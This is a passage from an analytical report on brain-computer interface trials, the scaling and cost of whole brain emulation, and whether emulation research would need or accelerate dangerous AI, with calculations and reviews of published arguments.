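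Pooling results across trials would help, but Tu (2026) finds in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that the participant groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete. The types of risk also differ. Doctors can place a Stentrode without opening the skull, but they then have to check that the vein it sits in stays open. Tu also counts the loss of a function that participants have come to rely on as a harm. For example, a person who speaks through an implant would lose the ability to speak again if the signal failed.

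### Writing signals in

Stimulating the brain precisely is harder than recording from it. A recording electrode can ignore neurons that software doesn't recognise, but a pulse of current affects whatever is near it. A common approximation for how far the effect reaches is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{I}{K}}$$

where $I$ is the current and $K$ describes how easily the cells respond. Experiments on the motor cortex of cats in the 1960s gave $K$ an average value of about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre. A pulse of 50 microamps would then reach about 0.2 millimetres, a volume that contains some 500 neurons in human cortex. The pulse also excites axons passing through, which carry the signal to cells much further away. Engineers can reduce the current to reach fewer cells, but they still can't choose which ones.

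Even if researchers could stimulate exactly the neurons they chose, they would need to know what pattern of activity to produce. A person using a brain-controlled cursor can see an error and correct it, and a decoder can learn from thousands of attempts. There is no comparable set of examples for putting a particular image or fact into someone's cortex.

Visual implants illustrate both difficulties. Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see spots of light, which engineers hope to arrange into shapes. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* estimates that the spots from one 96-channel array would cover only about 3 degrees of the visual field, not much wider than a thumb at arm's length. Researchers have tested a 1,024-channel version in monkeys, but whether it would suit people is unknown. Elon Musk, Neuralink's co-founder, says the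 company's visual implant, Blindsight, is ready, but Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* notes that no patient has received it.

The more successful devices connect to the nervous system at an earlier stage, where the code is simpler. PRIMA, which the Californian company Science Corporation is developing, is a chip with 378 light-driven pixels that surgeons place under the retina. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could see meaningfully better. Like the cochlear implant, PRIMA leaves the later processing to the patient's brain. It doesn't show how to write a memory, and nobody knows the code for one or which cells to stimulate.

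### Human trials in late 2026

The trials have different purposes, so electrode count is a poor way to rank them. The figures below for Precision Neuroscience, Science Corporation and the Chinese device NEO date from 2025, and those for Merge Labs date from its launch in January 2026.

| Device | Position and electrodes | People implanted | Main purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Threads in the motor cortex; 1,024 | Over 30, by the company's count | Controlling computers | FDA permission to start a pivotal trial |
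| Synchron Stentrode | In a blood vessel; 16 in the first version, fewer in the second | 10 with the first version, some with the second | Controlling computers | Second-version trials paused |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the speech area of the cortex; over 400 | First long-term participant in June 2026 | Speech | Early feasibility study |
| Precision Layer 7 | Thin film on the cortex; 1,024 | Dozens, all temporarily | Mapping the brain, with device control to follow | FDA clearance for up to 30 days' use |
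| Science PRIMA | Under the retina; 378 pixels | 38 in the main trial | Central vision | Application for European approval |
| NEO, from Tsinghua University and Neuracle | On the membrane around the brain; 8 | About 30 | Hand movement | Multi-centre trial |
| Merge Labs | Plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes | None | Not yet specific | Laboratory research |

NEO has less than a hundredth as many electrodes as the N1, but its eight channels are enough to trigger a robotic glove. It sits outside the brain's protective membrane, which makes the surgery gentler. Another Chinese programme, run by the company StairMed and researchers in Shanghai, puts flexible threads into the cortex as Neuralink does. Its first participant received the implant in March 2025.

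Neuralink's trial is the furthest along in the United States. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that the FDA had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" study, the kind that gathers the main evidence for an application to sell a device. The company didn't say how many people would take part or how long the study would last (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). People with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink still can't sell the implant, and the FDA has not approved any implanted BCI of this kind for general use.

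Company timetables have been unreliable. According to Clubic, Musk predicted in July 2024 that Neuralink would have about a thousand patients by 2026. As recently as June, Synchron was planning a pivotal trial for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), but by November it was redesigning a cable.

For medical use, the main constraint is now reliability over many years, along with the trials needed to demonstrate it. More electrodes would improve speech decoding, but participant T15 already talks to his family using 256. Patients can't yet get a fully implanted device with evidence that it will still work a decade later. Paradromics (2026) has started to collect such evidence in animals and reports more than four years of stable recordings, but from only two sheep. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces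 are here but long road ahead*, likewise describes an industry now concentrating on long-term safety and performance in everyday use.

### From a thousand channels to a whole brain

Modelling a brain from recordings would require vastly more neurons. Going from 1,024 channels to 86 billion neurons takes

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{86 \times 10^9}{1024}\right) \approx 26.3\ \text{doublings}$$

At one doubling every seven years, that comes to about 184 years, though this calculation is not a forecast. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reported a similar rate, finding that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown slightly faster, doubling every 5.9 years from 96 on BrainGate's first arrays in 2004 to 1,024 on Neuralink's in 2024.

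| Years per doubling | Basis | Years to 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | Stevenson and Kording's trend | 195 |
| 7 | Rounded trend | 184 |
| 5.9 | Electrodes per implant in people, 2004 to 2024 | 154 |
| 3.5 | Twice the rounded trend | 92 |
| 1 | Hypothetical | 26 |

The starting point is generous because it counts each channel as a neuron. If only 35.6 per cent of the N1's electrodes picked up exactly one neuron each, as in the BrainGate arrays, the count would start at about 365, and doubling it every seven years would take a decade longer to reach the same total. Calcium imaging has already recorded about a million neurons in mice, which would leave only 16 doublings, but nobody can use it in people.

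The growth rate matters less than whether electrodes could ever reach that many cells. If each electrode covers 0.004 cubic millimetres, a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need nearly 300 million of them, even if their ranges never overlapped. At 16 electrodes a thread, as on the N1, that is about 18 million threads. If each channel used 10 microwatts, the implants would give off almost 3,000 watts inside a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Each electrode would also have around 300 neurons within range, far more than software can tell apart.

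The main limit on recording a whole brain is access to the cells, because engineers can't make a spike travel further through tissue, though they can still reduce the power per channel and compress the data further. Getting around this limit would require a way to detect single spikes from a distance, which neither light nor ultrasound can yet do through a human skull.

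## Would reconstructing a brain from partial data need an AI that is already dangerous?

Nobody will have a complete recording of a human brain, and even a good scan leaves out much of how the cells behave, so software would have to fill the gaps. Some people hope that emulation could be a safer alternative to advanced AI. That hope would fail if only an advanced AI could fill the gaps, and there is an argument that this is so:

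1. Partial data about a brain fit many different brains.
2. A prior must choose among them.
3. A prior good enough to fill in a particular mind must itself model human thought.
4. A system with such a model is already about as capable as the mind it reconstructs.

How well the argument works depends on what is missing, because completing a broken axon and completing a person's beliefs are very different tasks.

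### What the data leave open

There is good evidence that partial data fit many brains. A model of mouse visual cortex produced realistic firing rates with the wrong wiring, and small circuits have the same problem. Steven Byrnes, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), quotes a book on a lobster circuit of thirty or so neurons. Biologists know its wiring, but after decades of recording and computer modelling they still can't fully explain how its few functions arise. (Byrnes adds that he hasn't checked the passage.)

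But many of the brains that fit the data may be equivalent, and the choice between two brains matters only if they would think or act differently. Swapping two neurons in a layer of an artificial network, along with all their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 10! (about 3.6 million) equivalent arrangements. Gwern notes in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* that networks that seem to have no parameters in common can turn out to be almost the same once their neurons are reordered this way.

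Bayes' rule shows what the prior contributes to that choice. For two candidate brains, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(B_1 \mid D)}{P(B_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid B_1)}{P(D \mid B_2)} \times \frac{P(B_1)}{P(B_2)}$$

If both brains were equally likely to produce the data, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the prior alone decides.

Suppose a person's EEG is equally consistent with their having had a childhood teacher called Smith or one called Okafor. If Smith is a hundred times as common in the area, the prior odds are 100 to 1 for Smith, so an AI would guess Smith and sometimes be wrong. A more intelligent AI might search the school's records, but then it would be using additional data. If 50 names are still equally likely after the AI has used everything available, it will pick the right one 2 per cent of the time, however intelligent it is. It would get five such facts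 right about once in 312 million attempts.

A better prior can help researchers infer more from the data, but it can't supply a fact that the data don't imply. Researchers can also take more measurements instead of relying on the prior, though this is much harder with a living person than with worms and flies, where it is easy.

### When does a prior become a mind?

A prior can be superhuman without being general. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence far better than a biologist could by hand, but it can't plan an experiment or hold a conversation. Similarly, a model could be excellent at predicting a neuron's electrical properties from its shape without doing anything like thinking.

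Gwern's proposal is a harder case. He would train one network on all available brain data, from recordings of single neurons to EEG, with each item labelled by brain region and individual. Each region's part of the network would learn to predict that region's data, and the parts together would have to reproduce measurements of the whole brain. Modellers would then adapt this "foundation brain model" to one person, scanning only the regions that best distinguish that person from others. The better the model, the less they would have to scan. Nobody has built such a model, and Gwern concedes he is "furiously handwaving" about how to train it on whole-brain measurements.

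Developers wouldn't need a general AI to train this network, but they might end up with one. If the network could fill in the missing parts of any human brain well enough for the result to run, it could probably also generate a working brain without data from any particular person. The claim that the system is about as capable as the mind it reconstructs would then be nearly true by definition. But most people can't do scientific research, so a typical generated mind wouldn't count as dangerous for its research ability until someone trained or altered it.

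An AI model might score how human a proposed set of connections looks without simulating any brain activity, much as PATHFINDER scores the shapes of neurons. In principle, a good enough model could guide a search for a brain with a high score, but with over a hundred trillion synapses to set, that search might never finish.

### Four kinds of missing data

| What is missing | What the prior must cover | AI required |
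|---|---|---|
| Parts of neurons in a full scan | What neurons look like | Specialised image software |
| Properties of cells, given a full scan and some recordings | How each type of cell behaves | Unclear; perhaps specialised models |
| Update rules | How molecules change neurons and synapses | Perhaps an AI that is nearly as good as human researchers |
| Almost everything except an EEG | How people think, and what happened to this person | Probably human-level, and still insufficient for a copy |

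**Tracing neurons** needs the least capable AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo whose author used the AI model Claude extensively for rough calculations, cites a mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex in which experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the software's errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. At the pace of PATHFINDER, a tool that models only the shapes of neurons, it would take about 18 billion. Nothing suggests that removing the remaining work would require an AI that models thought.

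**Fitting the cells' properties** is a less clear case. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's artificial networks, trained with ordinary methods, recovered the activity of unrecorded neurons from exact wiring and a few recordings. Specialised models also seem suited to Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to infer function from structure. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their main example recovers only one electrical property from a neuron's structure. That would leave out the changes in gene activity and cell shape that happen over minutes, hours or days.

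If structure doesn't determine these properties, modellers may be tempted to train the whole model until it behaves correctly. The essay objects that an algorithm that works is much easier to find than the one humans use. The trained model might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then drift away from human behaviour as its non-human learning rules took effect. In that case, the finished model could be dangerous even if the fitting software was harmless, and copying a trustworthy person would no longer be enough to make the model trustworthy.

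**Discovering the update rules** is a research problem. According to the memo, laboratories could grow neurons, stimulate them and then destroy them to measure their molecules. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion, but treats the number needed as unknown. Simulating the molecules instead would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement with current methods, though AI might find cheaper ones.

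The rules may also have to be accurate. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all change learning or emotion through molecular processes, whereas people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. According to the memo, this suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, or might be "effectively drunk or insane".

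The memo states that functionalization "requires near-AGI capabilities". Elsewhere its author writes only that it is unclear how much progress people can make without such capabilities. This weaker claim fits the evidence better. Biologists already grow, stimulate and stain neurons, and a million measurements would cost about as much as the lowest estimate for a mouse connectome. A very capable AI would help choose experiments and find rules in the results. But almost nobody is working on the problem, so the lack of progress may reflect neglect as much as difficulty.

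**Inferring a person from EEG** fits the four premises best. A small file might be enough to describe how a person differs from the average, but an EEG contains little of that information. To fill in the rest, a system would have to use very weak evidence to work out what the person believes, remembers and would decide. This would take a detailed model of human thought, and a system with one could probably do a great deal of other intellectual work.

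It would still have only a 2 per cent chance of naming the teacher. When the signal from an implant is unclear, a speech decoder's language model writes something plausible. A more capable AI would do the same with somebody's memories, and its inventions would be harder to detect. A dangerous AI may therefore be necessary for a convincing upload from EEG, but it wouldn't be enough to make a copy.

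### Do modellers have to understand the brain first?

Byrnes agrees with most emulation researchers that the first step is to map a human connectome. Some of them would then measure how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, connect model neurons according to the map and run the result. Byrnes thinks this will fail unless people first reverse-engineer the brain, which means working out what its parts are for and how they do it.

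One of his examples concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. A program that produces a pulse every few minutes is easy to write, but building a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of the individual neurons took researchers decades, even though the cells were unusually accessible and the researchers knew what behaviour they had to explain. The neurons synchronise without using synapses or electrical junctions. In the model published in 2008, they do so by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as inputs.

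Another example is that people come to dislike a food that made them ill, though the nausea may come hours after the meal. In the insular cortex, two chemical processes start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds of input would get data that made no sense, and might not know why.

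Byrnes's other examples include a junction between three neurons instead of two, changes in gene activity inside neurons and supporting cells, and receptors that can alter almost anything in a cell over almost any timescale. He suspects the brain has about as many kinds of peculiar low-level parts as it has functional circuits. If so, characterising the parts would be no easier than understanding the circuits. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand circuits, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body.

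His main point is that when a simulation doesn't match the brain, modellers who don't know what a part is for can't tell whether they have left out something essential. Modellers who understand the part's function can work out which measurement is missing and whether a simpler substitute would do.

Understanding the brain's algorithms would itself be dangerous. An emulation made without that understanding might be, in Byrnes's description, an uninterpretable "binary blob" that could do nothing except be one particular person. He would welcome that, because a trustworthy person's emulation could work on AI safety without anyone easily turning it into something else. A reverse-engineered emulation would consist of learning algorithms that people could read and alter. Someone could give it ten times as much cortex, or replace its human drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes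 has argued elsewhere that people would probably understand the brain's algorithms well enough to build AGI before they could emulate a brain. Even if uploads came first, he expects a published method to lead to brain-like AGI within a couple of years.

Unlike the numbered argument, his doesn't depend on using a dangerous AI as a tool. Human neuroscientists could do all the work and still discover how to build a dangerous AI.

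The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes. Hanson argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be largely isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. He says artificial ears and eyes work for this reason. If he is right, scientists don't need a theory of how the brain thinks in order to emulate it. Anders Sandberg's definition of emulation in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) also includes no step for developing such a theory. Schons describes emulations in his Asimov Press essay as tools for studying the brain's solutions, so in his view a working model would come before much of the understanding.

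The fly model partly supports Hanson, because it predicted many feeding responses without a theory of feeding. But its errors came from the kinds of detail Byrnes warns about, such as neuropeptides. Cochlear implants are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because they leave most of the processing to the brain. Hanson's view seems reasonable for fast electrical signals, but Byrnes's is more convincing for learning, hormones and anything else that takes hours.

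A group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" at an emulation workshop proposed using machine learning in place of an understanding of the brain. A participant explains in a comment on Byrnes's post that researchers would film mice in a laboratory full of sensors and train a network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's parameters from scans of the mice's brains. "No neuroscience required, strictly speaking," the participant writes, though it would help. This avoids Byrnes's problem by not trying to match the brain's internal workings, so the result would be an imitation unless someone showed that the scans had made it work like the brain.

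*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that even a project that aims only to copy a brain will produce dangerous components along the way. Long before it could emulate a whole brain, it would need accurate models of single neurons, including how they learn, and AI companies could use those models. Even a project that tried to copy a brain without studying it would in practice have to test its methods on small samples, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. The project could leave out learning, but then the emulation might be accurate for half a minute and useless after ten minutes.

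The essay, which was not written by a neuroscientist, concedes that AI has so far taken little from neuroscience. It attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out, which may be the reason. The danger also depends on the brain's learning rules being better in some respect than the ones AI developers already use, and nobody has shown that they are.

### How soon could emulation follow AGI?

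*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also considers how quickly people could emulate a human if AGI already existed. It estimates that the work would take roughly a year even if a superintelligent AI removed every obstacle except the physical ones.

| Step | Estimated time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3 to 12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons take 1 to 3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
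| Mouse validation | 2 to 4 months | Researchers scan and emulate at least one mouse, then compare its behaviour |
| Human scan | 2 to 4 months | Technicians prepare and image the tissue |
| All three in sequence | 7 to 20 months | |

The memo is inconsistent about the total time. It gives about 6 months as the most optimistic case and more than 12 as more realistic, but the opening summary says "several years". It also calls the steps "largely serial" in one place but elsewhere has mouse scanning and microscope manufacture running alongside functionalization.

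How long functionalization would take depends on how many measurements it needs, which is unknown. Two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and one to check them, would be enough if molecular simulations supplied most of the information. Neurons in a dish may learn differently from neurons in a brain, and finding out whether they do could require more batches.

The memo's plan for the human scan relies on the same untested imaging speed that would let 16,000 microscopes finish in a year. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, and more if chemistry took several weeks first. Nobody has close to that many. The table allows no time to build them, so factories would have to start building them before the mouse tests had shown which design was right.

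Validation in mice looks like the most optimistic step. At natural speed, checking that an emulated mouse still learned normally after six months would take six months, and a person would expect to live much longer than that in an emulation. The memo acknowledges that long-term behaviour is especially hard to check and that a cautious project might want to emulate monkeys before a human.

A superintelligence might find a faster way to scan. The memo covers two alternatives. X-ray imaging can resolve details smaller than 40 nanometres without slicing the tissue, but at its present speed it would take millions of years to scan a human brain. The other uses viruses to give every neuron a genetic barcode while the brain is still alive, and nobody has mapped a whole brain's synapses that way. The author is sceptical of unknown methods too, but admits to not trying very hard to think of any. A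 year is therefore a reasonable guess based on current biology, not a lower limit set by physics. The estimate also assumes superintelligence from the start, so it can't show that emulation requires it.

### Dangerous AI in late 2026

If "dangerous" means passing a developer's published threshold for severe harm, dangerous AI already exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

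- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra widely with additional safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). On 5 November, the company gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and offered it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* adds that OpenAI rates this model High for biology and chemistry but below High for improving AI itself.

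It is less clear whether any AI can do general research at human level. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the usual pace of AI development. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that the company wrote in its stock-market filing of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, and in the version of 10 November that the threshold should be treated as already reached. Treating it as reached triggers additional precautions but doesn't mean that Anthropic's models can improve themselves unaided.

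METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the acceleration could be due to using AI in research. But an AI researcher can often test a change to a program within hours, whereas a biologist testing an update rule may have to wait months for neurons to mature.

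Dangerous AI has therefore arrived before human emulation, at least by the developers' thresholds, which disappoints anyone who hoped that emulations would come first. This order doesn't show that emulation requires dangerous AI, because one technology can precede another without being needed for it. Astra can break into computers without a model of anybody's brain, and its cybersecurity rating doesn't measure whether it could work out how a synapse changes over a week.

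The fly offers a more direct test, because biologists have its complete wiring and can watch it learn to avoid a smell. If a laboratory using only specialised models worked out the update rules well enough to predict what a fly would remember days later, the claim that functionalization needs near-AGI would look much weaker. Strong support for the claim would come from such laboratories failing repeatedly and a general AI then succeeding with the same data.

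## Could emulation or brain data be a competitive route to advanced AI?

Developers could try to reach advanced AI by running brain emulations as workers, copying the brain's learning algorithms, or training ordinary AI models on brain recordings. At present prices, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost far more than an hour of a person's. The brain's algorithms might be much cheaper to run, but no one knows what they are.

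### What would it cost to run an emulation?

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition starts from a fairly detailed model in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. In this model, each neuron has five compartments, each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use, and everything updates 10,000 times a second. The table gives the amount of computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

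| Part | Number in a human brain | FLOP per second for each | Total FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | $3.0 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ |

An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, performs about 67 trillion such operations a second, so running the model at the speed of a living brain would take about 209,000 H100s. The H100 is much faster at the large matrix multiplications that AI models rely on, but the brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for a simulation to use that extra speed.

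Moving the data is harder still. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads them all 10,000 times a second, the processors would have to fetch 27 billion billion bytes every second. An H100 can fetch 3 trillion bytes a second, so this would take 9 million of them.

Most of this work is wasted, because a neuron in the cortex fires only about one to five times a second. A better program would update a synapse only when a spike arrived, calculating in one step how the synapse had changed since the previous spike. That takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 a second. With this method and less precise arithmetic, about 5,000 H100s could do the calculations.

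Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. The memo doubles the storage per synapse to allow for long-term learning, then saves some by rounding the numbers. This leaves about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80:

$$\frac{3.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{GB}}{80\ \text{GB}} \approx 44{,}000$$

The memo's central estimate is 20,000 processors, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Only the top of that range keeps all the synapses. The central estimate assumes modellers can delete enough weak synapses to save nearly half the memory, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work afterwards. Deletion is particularly risky in a copy of a person, whose memories may depend on some of those synapses. If the numbers that track learning can't be rounded, the total rises to about 56,000 processors.

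At $2 an hour each, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. They could run the emulation somewhat faster than a living brain, but the speed is limited because they have to exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated brain time. At five times human speed, each step would have to finish in 20 microseconds, and computing the neurons alone takes 11. Ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds, less than the neurons need. An hour of the emulation's thought would cost between $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at human speed, or 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour.

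Emulation compares even less favourably with AI. Writing a 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at the memo's prices for leading models. An emulation that spent three hours on it at human speed would cost $120,000. The AI's first draft might well be worse, and the AI might need many more tokens for reasoning and checking, but even a thousand times as many would cost only $30 to $90.

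Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices that contain the memo's calculations. The arithmetic is sound, but the result is optimistic compared with what anyone has achieved. Feng's team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 processors. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a brain, so running it in real time at the same efficiency would take about 1.7 million processors. This is only a rough check because the processors and models differ from the memo's.

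### Which assumptions matter most?

Simpler models of neurons could cut the calculations for each neuron by a factor of about 100, but the computer would still need about as many processors, because that number depends on the memory needed to store the synapses. If each processor had four times as much memory, the computer would need only a quarter as many, though each would probably cost more to rent.

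Simulating the brain in more detail could require an absurd amount of computing power. The memo cites a simulation of one chemical signalling pathway inside a single synapse, in which ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Running it in real time would take 864,000 cores per synapse, or about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ cores for 170 trillion synapses. An emulation is practical only if simple update rules can replace most of this chemistry, and nobody has yet worked out those rules.

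Distillation could reduce the cost the most. Modellers would train a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's activity or behaviour, then run the network instead. The memo compares its figures with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching the brain's abilities takes around $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Fifteen H100s could supply that for $30 an hour, less than the professional's wage, provided the network also fitted in their memory.

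A distilled network would only imitate the brain unless it kept the brain's internal steps. It might learn to respond as the person would over the next few seconds, but learning how the person's beliefs change over years could require running the full emulation through years of experience to produce examples. Each year of experience would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed. If the emulation is conscious, collecting this data would also mean putting somebody through those years.

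The memo argues that even a cheap emulation would lose to AI, because evolution had to build the brain from cells and devoted much of it to tasks other than abstract thought. That may be true, but the brain runs on about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s can draw 14 million watts. Most of the emulation's cost comes from reproducing cells on hardware that doesn't suit them. Someone who understood what the cells computed could write a program suited to the hardware that did the same thing.

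### Would emulation research produce brain-like AI first?

This possibility worries people who would otherwise welcome emulation, because such a program need not have anybody's memories or motives. A 2011 workshop held by the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, considered whether to speed up emulation technology. Its report, as quoted in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, concluded that humanity should not, because doing so would probably bring superintelligence sooner. The group put the chance of a good outcome at 14 per cent if AI built from scratch came first, but acknowledged many shortcomings in how it collected opinions.

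One person in the discussion doubted that brain-like AI would come before emulation, arguing that knowing how a neuron works is no more help in building a mind than knowing how a transistor works. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, and that researchers can copy how the brain arranges them, starting with its simpler parts.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes an informal poll answered by 32 people at a conference in January 2011. Eight expected the first human-level AI to be something like an emulation, 12 expected it to be inspired by the brain, and 12 expected it to be entirely artificial. It's hard to say which of the last two descriptions fits large language models better, because artificial neural networks took their basic idea from biology but have borrowed little from it since.

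The essay that calls emulation research net harmful takes the workshop's concern further. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be very good for humanity, but that solving 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, because AI companies could use the partial results. The author compares this with AI safety research, which the author believes has sped up AI without finding out how to make it safe. Keeping the whole project secret could avoid the problem in principle, but the author doubts that such a large, long project could stay secret.

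Byrnes, however, argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that better brain maps would make AI safer, because they would reveal much more about human motives than about human learning.

Byrnes's argument rests on a theory of how the brain divides its work. The cortex, the cerebellum and a few other areas learn from experience, using algorithms that he considers the main source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain, among other things, the innate drives that make pain unpleasant and company welcome. A map of an adult's cortex mostly shows what that person has learned, and gives only indirect clues about how they learned it. The hypothalamus, by contrast, contains hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map of it would help researchers work out what each one does.

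Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives before the learning algorithms. Otherwise, they could build a powerful learner without knowing how to make it care about people. He thinks neuroscience is going in the wrong order, since most researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex.

Some of this could apply to AI that isn't modelled on the brain. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne note that developers train today's language models partly on people's approval or disapproval of their answers. This changes what a model does but seems not to change its internal goals. They hope that maps of the deep-brain circuits behind reward, self-control and social behaviour would suggest better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training.

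That is possible, but a map would be only a start. Many circuits in the hypothalamus communicate through neuropeptides, which a wiring diagram doesn't show and which caused errors in the fly model. Byrnes himself wants the maps to include neuropeptides and their receptors. Even if developers fully understood the circuit that makes people enjoy company, they wouldn't know from that what should play the same role in a language model.

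The essay on net harm partly agrees with Byrnes about mapping, and each may be right about a different kind of research. Scanning the hypothalamus reveals little about learning, but working out the update rules requires studying learning. An emulation that could form memories would need both kinds of research.

### How much would this speed up AI?

The memo estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that the relevant research costs about $1.4 billion a year:

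$$0.03 \times \frac{\$100\ \text{million}}{\$1.4\ \text{billion per year}} \approx 0.002\ \text{years} \approx 0.8\ \text{days}$$

The 3 per cent comes partly from a list of 20 important advances in AI. The memo credits neuroscience with a strong influence on two of them, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It finds a weak influence on five and none on the other 13, including the transformer. Even in the weak cases, the influence may have gone from AI to neuroscience. AI researchers developed temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found that dopamine cells behave in a similar way.

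Neither number is well grounded. Sorting the advances was a matter of judgement, and counting them gives a small trick the same weight as the transformer. The memo gives several other figures for relevant neuroscience spending, from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year. With these, the result would range from about 2.2 days to 0.3 days.

A small average effect can also come from a small chance of a large one. In an alternative calculation, the memo supposes that neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance each decade of making a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. A $100 million project would be 0.7 per cent of the decade's spending, so its share of that chance is 0.14 per cent, or about 1 in 700. The average speed-up is still only 2.6 days, but the concern is that AI could arrive five years early.

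Both calculations treat a dollar spent on emulation as equal to a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience. The essay on net harm rejects this assumption because emulation research deliberately targets the mechanisms that produce intelligence. The history of AI can't settle the disagreement, since nobody has yet had a brain algorithm worth copying in full. The closest thing to a test is the controller that Jin, Zhu and colleagues built on the fly's wiring. It moved a virtual fly better than random networks did, but the wiring evolved for that task.

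### Can brain recordings improve ordinary AI?

Developers could instead keep the usual kind of network and add brain recordings to its training data. This might help if a brain recording of someone listening to a sentence contains information about its meaning that is hard to learn from the sound alone.

Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva tried this with speech models in work presented in 2025. They took models already trained on large amounts of audio and trained them further to predict fMRI scans of people listening to stories. Afterwards the models did better on a range of speech tasks and relied less on low-level features of sound to predict brain activity. This is encouraging for models that recognize words well but represent their meaning poorly. It isn't evidence that scans would help a leading language model, which has already learned a lot about meaning from text.

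These experiments need the same kind of control that exposed the problems with the EEG-to-text systems. Extra training on the stories might improve a model even if the scans contributed nothing. To measure what the brain data added, researchers have to compare the model with one trained on the same audio but with scans matched to the wrong moments.

Brain data is also extremely scarce. A person reading 250 words a minute covers about 20,000 tokens an hour, so recording people while they read the 2 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama-70b would take about 100 million hours. The 49 hours of EEG from one person reading Sherlock Holmes are about a two-millionth of that. Unless an hour of recording is vastly more useful for training than the text read in that hour, brain data can only adjust a model that has learned nearly everything from other sources.

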